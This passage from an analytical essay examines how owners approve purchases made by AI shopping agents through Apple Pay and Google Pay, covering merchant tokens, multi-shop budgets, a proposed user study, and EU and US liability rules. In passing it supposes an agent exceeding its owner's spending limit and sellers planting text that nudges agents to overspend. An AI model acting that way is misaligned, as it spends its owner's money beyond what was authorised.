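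Apple Pay also combines a protected key and button with a description that comes from ordinary software. But iOS draws the sheet, so tampering with a shop's website wouldn't be enough to show one total and charge another. The sheet gives the total and the shop's name in plain words. One press approves one card payment, which the buyer can dispute later, whereas Bybit's signers unknowingly handed over a whole wallet.

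The closest parallel to the signers' case is a payment sheet for shoes in the wrong size that shows only "Subtotal" and the price. Like the data on the signers' devices, the sheet contains nothing false but leaves out what the person needs to know.

A second screen protects users from a compromised first device only if they compare the two. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) demonstrates this for a system that shows each web transaction again on another device. If the user compares the details, the system stays secure as long as one of the two devices is uncompromised. The paper also models a user who confirms without comparing. In that case, an attacker who controlled the first device could change the transaction and the user would approve it on the second. The system still resisted phishing and stolen passwords, but it no longer protected the user from the device where the transaction began,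 which in agent shopping is the device where the agent works.

### When the sheet is the only review

Someone who buys shoes without an agent has already seen them on the product page and chosen the size, so they need the payment sheet only to spot last-minute surprises. When an agent fills the cart, the payment sheet may be the only information its owner has for checking the purchase.

The owner then has to compare the sheet with their memory of a request they may have made hours earlier. They could catch a large price difference this way. Someone who expected to pay about $85 will probably question a total of $185, but they are less likely to question $94, because delivery or tax could explain it.

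The agent company's app could show the original request beside the order before the payment sheet opens. Results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that this would help, and results from Li and colleagues suggest that the comparison should be quick, without the owner having to open the shop's website.

Involving the owner earlier might also help. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a simulated agent searched for listed products, chose the cheapest offer and added it to the cart, while participants looked for errors at checkpoints along the way. For the shoes, a checkpoint at the product page would let the owner see the size while the other sizes and prices were still on the screen.

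### An experiment with real payment sheets

No study appears to have tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes on an Apple Pay or Google Pay sheet. Existing experiments use text messages, mock approval screens or recordings, and their error rates may not apply to a familiar sheet showing the person's own card.

A suitable experiment could recruit people who already use Apple Pay and have each order 20 items from a test shop over two weeks. The shop would open a genuine Apple Pay sheet on the participant's phone but never submit the payment. Sixteen orders would match the participant's request. The other four would each contain one error: a wrong size, a more expensive model, an unrequested extra or an old delivery address. The errors need to be fairly rare because people who expect one in every second order will check more carefully than they normally would.

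The researchers would randomly assign half the participants to fill their own carts and half to have an agent do it, and the shop would introduce the same four errors into every cart. Within each half, they would randomly show some people a payment sheet with only a subtotal and others a sheet listing each item and its size. The results would show how much less often people notice errors when an agent has shopped for them, and how much the itemized sheet helps.

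Participants also need a reason to care whether an order is correct. In experiments on payment fraud by Open Banking (2021), a UK body, people decided whether to make or cancel three hypothetical payments in an app. They earned more for making legitimate payments and less for making fraudulent ones. The shopping experiment could similarly pay a bonus for each correct order participants approve and deduct money for each wrong one, so that refusing every order would earn nothing.

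The main results would be the share of wrong orders approved and the share of correct orders refused. Reading time would also be useful, and a smaller group could wear eye trackers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded where 36 people looked while a coding agent gave them work that was correct, visibly broken or subtly flawed. On a payment sheet, eye tracking could distinguish people who never looked at the size from those who looked at it and still approved the order.

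The study would need to be larger than most so far. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 55 to 45 percent in the share of wrong orders approved, the researchers would need about 390 independent decisions on each side of the comparison. But each person's four decisions are likely to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 620 decisions, or 155 people, on each side. Both comparisons could use the same 310 people. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per screen, which helps explain why their final comparison was inconclusive.

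Another group could approve the same orders by tapping an on-screen button instead of double-pressing the side button. The double press may make people pause and read, or it may become as automatic as a tap. If both groups approved the same number of wrong orders, the double press would still keep software from approving a payment, but there would be no reason to expect it to make the owner more careful.

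## Can one confirmation cover later purchases, and who bears the loss?

The owner of an agent that shops every few days would have to press a button for each purchase, unless one press could cover many. Apple Pay already allows this for gym memberships, hotel bookings and store-card top-ups, but only for one shop at a time. The owner of a shopping agent is more likely to want a rule such as "spend up to $200 a month at whichever of these shops is cheapest".

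### How a shop charges again without a press

An ordinary payment cryptogram works only once, so a gym can't use January's to collect February's fee. It needs a merchant token, a stored credential that lets one merchant charge one person's card again without a new confirmation. The token doesn't depend on the phone, so it keeps working after the person upgrades the phone or removes the card from it. Apple describes the process to payment companies roughly as follows:

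1. The shop adds the terms of the future charges to its payment request, and the payment sheet displays them.
2. The person approves, and Apple Pay sends the card network the device account number and a cryptogram.
3. The network returns a merchant token with its own cryptogram.
4. The shop uses both to make the first charge and receives a reference number.
5. For later charges, the shop sends only the token and the reference number.

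When a customer confirms a gym membership in January, the gym collects the June fee without another button press or a new cryptogram from a chip. If the card's issuer doesn't support merchant tokens, Apple Pay still shows the terms on the payment sheet but gives the merchant the usual device account number.

Apple documents three kinds of request in *PKRecurringPaymentRequest*, *PKDeferredPaymentRequest* and *PKAutomaticReloadPaymentRequest*. In each, the shop can add a billing agreement for the person to read before approving.

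| Request | What the sheet can show | What the terms limit | How the person cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring, such as a gym membership | A description, the price, the billing interval and any trial period | The amount and timing, unless the terms let them vary | On the shop's site or app |
| Deferred, such as a hotel booking | A description, the amount, the charge date and any deadline for free cancellation | One later charge | With the shop, before the deadline to avoid a fee |
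| Automatic reload, such as a store-card top-up | A description, the top-up amount and the balance that triggers it | The size of each top-up | On the shop's site or app |

These limits are mostly promises by the shop. Apple allows recurring payments that vary in amount and frequency, such as those for a meal delivery service. Apple's documents don't describe a maximum that the token enforces, so the token might still work if a shop broke its agreement by charging too much.

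Automatic reload is the riskiest of the three for an agent. Apple's request has fields for the top-up amount and the trigger balance, but none for the number of top-ups. If an agent can spend from a store account that reloads by $50 whenever it runs low, each purchase can trigger another top-up. The agent could then spend several times that amount in a day, even though the owner pressed the button only once, for $50.

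Cancelling is also less reliable than it looks. The Wallet app lists preauthorised payments, and from there the person can open the shop's own page or revoke the authorisation. Apple says revoking asks the shop to stop charging that payment method but doesn't cancel the subscription. Some charges may still go through. Removing the card from Wallet doesn't cancel anything either.

Apple's guide for payment companies sounds firmer, warning that a revoked merchant token will fail if a shop tries to use it. The two accounts may differ because some shops hold a device account number instead of a merchant token. In any case, Westpac's *How do I stop recurring payments I made with Apple Pay* tells the New Zealand bank's customers to cancel with the business itself. An owner who stopped trusting an agent would have to cancel separately with every shop the agent had used.

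### Google Pay's equivalent

Google Pay has the same three categories. *New enhancements for merchant initiated transactions with the Google Pay API* (Mengelt, Tu and Patel, 2026) explains that shops could always charge a stored card later, but couldn't fully describe those charges in the payment request. Shops can now specify the price, billing period and any introductory offer for a subscription, the exact time of a deferred charge, or the trigger and amount for a reload. In Google's sample request, a subscription costs $9.99 a month.

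Google's *Merchant Initiated Transactions (MITs)* says that the payment sheet shows these billing details. A shop can describe only one of the three types in each request, and can include a link to a page where the person manages the payment. Mengelt and colleagues announced in April 2026 that the features were available, but Google's documentation still refers to an early access programme.

Google says the shop remains responsible for charging the customer for reloads as agreed. The buyer can see information about later charges on the sheet, but Google doesn't appear to enforce the terms.

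### Why "$200 a month at several shops" doesn't fit

Suppose an owner tells an agent to keep the house stocked with groceries, cleaning supplies and cat food. The agent may use three shops and spend up to $200 a month in total.

The owner could approve a recurring payment at each of the three shops. With a limit of $200 at each, the agent could spend $600. Splitting the budget into $100, $60 and $40 would keep the total at $200, but the agent couldn't spend $70 at the second shop when cat food was on sale. No shop can see what the other two have charged, so none of them can enforce the owner's overall limit.

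With a multi-merchant sheet, which uses Apple's *PKPaymentTokenContext*, one press could approve payments of $100, $60 and $40 to three shops. But according to Apple's *PKPaymentRequest*, a request can't combine multi-merchant and recurring payments, because it can use only one optional payment type. The owner would therefore need to press again every month, and the sheet would fix each shop's share before the agent had compared prices.

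In the Apple developer forum thread *ApplePay deferred payments*, a developer called distantsuns asked whether Apple Pay could make deferred payments to "a suite of stores" or whether the user had to approve each store first. An Apple engineer described merchant tokens in reply but offered no way to share an approval between stores.

Apple's payment request has a delegation field for requests that another entity makes on behalf of the merchant, but Apple lists no field for software that acts on behalf of the buyer.

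With existing tools, a prepaid card would come closer to a monthly limit across all shops. The owner could approve a recurring payment of $200 a month to load the card and let the agent spend only from it. The card's issuer would decline purchases at any shop once the money ran out. But unspent money would carry over, so after a month with little spending the agent could have almost $400. The Apple Pay sheet would also name the prepaid card company as payee, so the owner's confirmation wouldn't limit which shops the agent used or what it bought.

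### What one press would have to approve

For one press to approve the $200 rule, the sheet would need to show the rule itself. At a minimum, it would have to state:

- the monthly total, and whether it includes tax and delivery
- the names of the three shops
- the kinds of goods the agent may buy
- the delivery address
- the date the permission ends
- the purchases for which the agent still has to ask

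The device would then need to sign those terms, or a hash of them, so that nobody could raise the limit later. The standard Apple Pay token has no field for a monthly budget. A shop could put the rule in the optional order data that Apple hashes, but only that shop would check it.

Only someone who sees every charge can enforce the total. Apple doesn't, because it knows which merchants hold a preauthorised payment but not what the person bought or how much they paid. The company that runs the agent may see all the orders, but the rule is meant to restrain its own software. The card's issuer and the card network are better placed to enforce the total, since they handle every charge on the card and can refuse any of them.

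Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa and OpenAI plan to let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can use and decide when it needs approval. If Visa enforces the caps itself, a misled agent couldn't exceed them. Axios doesn't describe how enforcement would work.

Even a simple cap needs careful accounting. Suppose the agent has spent $150 and two shops each request $40 at the same moment. Either charge alone would bring the total to $190, but both would bring it to $230. The system has to reserve the money for one charge before it checks the other against the cap. It also needs rules for refunds, orders that span two months, and groceries whose final price depends on their weight.

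A limit on which goods an agent can buy is harder to enforce than a spending limit. Card payments can include a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of business. The code could distinguish a supermarket from a jeweller, but it doesn't show whether the supermarket sold cat food or a television. Checking the goods requires an itemised order from the shop, like the signed cart in AP2, and someone other than the agent to compare it with the rule. Fixed code can easily check a rule like "nothing over $60" but would struggle with "household things".

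### A press for every purchase, or a budget?

The companies involved expect preset limits to replace individual approvals for at least some purchases. ChatGPT Wallet currently requires a check for every purchase, but OpenAI told Steele that it expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time. Mastercard's *Encoding trust*, a 2026 report on agent payments, also predicts that people will approve conditions in advance instead of approving each transaction.

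Mastercard profits when people make more card payments, so its forecast deserves some caution. Customers seem less eager than the forecast implies. In a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries that Mastercard cites, 9 percent were open to letting an agent buy on its own within limits they had set.

Delegation has advantages. The agent can buy at 3 a.m., before a sale ends, without waking anyone. The owner can think carefully about a budget once instead of glancing at thirty payment sheets. Software is also much better than people at some of the checking. A card issuer's system will always catch a charge that brings the month's total to $201, which a tired owner might miss.

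A budget limits how much an agent can lose, but it doesn't improve the agent's choices. The thrifty shopper's agent in the AgentLAB example could buy four of the $49.99 T-shirts for $199.96 and stay within a $200 cap. The purchases wouldn't trigger an alert, and the owner might find out only from the statement or the parcels. Sellers would also have a reason to plant text that nudges agents to spend close to their limits.

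Requiring a button press for each purchase at least gives the owner a chance to stop the first unwanted one, though earlier experiments with approval screens found that people often fail to use that chance. The press still matters most when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, and those purchases are rare enough for the prompts to be bearable.

Mastercard expects delegation to spread fastest in routine purchases such as regular grocery shopping and utility contracts. Letting one confirmation cover later purchases seems sensible for routine groceries. If the agent reorders the same cat food from the same shop at nearly the same price, another button press adds little. It adds much more when the shop or delivery address is new, the price is unusually high, or the shop won't take the item back. I think it also adds more for utility contracts, because one bad choice can cost money every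 month.

### What European law counts as authorised

When a purchase goes wrong, the owner's right to a refund from the bank depends first on whether they authorised the payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank's record that someone used the card or phone correctly isn't necessarily enough to prove either that the payer authorised the payment or that they were grossly negligent.

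This rule suits wallet payments, because a thief who adds a stolen card to their own phone leaves records that look normal. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but a grossly negligent customer can bear the whole loss.

Dynamic linking becomes awkward when nobody knows the final amount. EU rules deal with this in several ways:

- **A maximum amount.** A shop can ask the bank to block money on the card if the payer agrees to the exact sum. The authentication code is valid for that sum, so an online grocer can block $90 and charge $84.20, but it can't use the same code to charge $95.
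- **A fixed series.** For repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, the payer authenticates when setting up the series, and the bank can skip the check on later payments.
- **Charges that the shop starts.** The payer authenticates when giving permission online, and the shop can then charge varying amounts. If the permission didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, the payer generally has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund.
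- **A batch.** One authentication can cover payments to several payees if the code is specific to the total and to the named payees.

The batch rule probably doesn't cover a month of purchases the agent hasn't chosen yet, because it applies to a batch of payments that the payer has agreed to make. It still looks like the closest rule to the $200 budget, since both set one total for several shops.

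It is also unclear whether an agent's order counts as a charge that the shop starts. Google describes such charges as those a shop processes while the user isn't actively in session, and an agent shopping at night fits that wording. But the buyer's software, not the shop, decides to place the order, so a regulator could reasonably treat the buyer as having started the payment. Each order would then need authentication or an exemption, such as the one for small payments.

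PSD2 also lets a customer and bank agree on spending limits for a card or other means of payment. A $200 limit agreed with the bank therefore has a firmer legal basis than one the owner only typed into a chat with the agent.

The EU is replacing these rules, but not soon. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new Payment Services Regulation and an accompanying directive on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Berryman (2026) noticed in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament's online tracker still listed the Council's first-reading position as awaited on 2 November. Under EU procedure, that position goes back to Parliament for a second reading.

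The regulation's measures will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after official publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. If publication came in January 2027, they would start to apply between July and October 2028. Radiocor highlights measures against fraudsters who impersonate a customer's payment provider, which is a different problem from an agent mistakenly buying the wrong shoes from an honest shop.

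### What US law counts as unauthorised

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards, and different rules cover credit cards. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If a card is lost or stolen, the consumer's liability is usually capped at $50 if they report it within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, and at $500 if they report it later. They can lose more if they don't report an unauthorised transfer on a statement for over 60 days.

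Under an exception in Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone their card is liable if that person spends more than they were allowed to, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker. By analogy, an owner who gave an agent a debit card and a $200 limit might be liable if the agent spent $260.

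The analogy isn't perfect, because software isn't a "person" under the regulation. A bank might argue that the owner made the payment with a tool, while the owner might argue that the agent's company made it without authority. Federal law on electronic contracts allows software to form a contract if its action is legally attributable to the person it binds, but leaves the hard question of attribution to other law.

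For credit cards, Regulation Z limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A use counts as authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so an owner who handed an agent the card would also have trouble calling its purchases unauthorised. Credit cards do give stronger rights over the goods, because the cardholder can dispute a charge for something the shop didn't deliver as agreed, normally within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge.

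### An approved purchase of the wrong item

Fortune lists overspending and buying the wrong item among banks' and retailers' worries about AI agents. Overspending, wrong purchases, theft and mistakes by the shop each lead to a different kind of dispute.

| What happened | Did the owner authorise the payment? | Where to seek the money |
|---|---|---|
| A thief pays with the owner's card | No | The bank |
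| The agent spends $260 against a $200 limit | Open to dispute, especially if only the agent knew the limit | The bank or the agent's company |
| A shop charges $30 for a $9.99 subscription | Only the agreed $9.99 | The shop, then the bank |
| The owner approves size 10 and the shop sends size 9 | Yes | The shop, then possibly the card issuer |
| The agent orders size 9 and the owner approves it by mistake | Yes | The shop's returns desk or the agent's company |

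In the last case, the owner pressed the button, the bank paid the right shop the right amount, and the shop sent what the agent ordered. Mastercard calls this kind of payment "technically authorized" even though it may not reflect what the user intended. Better evidence that the owner pressed the button would only weaken the owner's claim against the bank.

Returning the shoes is then the simplest remedy. EU consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. Exceptions include custom-made goods and hotel bookings for specific dates. US federal law has no equivalent general right for online purchases, so the buyer often depends on the shop's policy.

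If the shop refuses a return, the owner could try to recover the money from the company behind the agent. OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet preserves existing card protections for "eligible disputes". This keeps the cardholder's existing rights against the bank or shop but doesn't commit OpenAI to paying for an agent's mistake. Unless the company's terms or a court provide otherwise, the owner bears the cost of shoes that don't fit.
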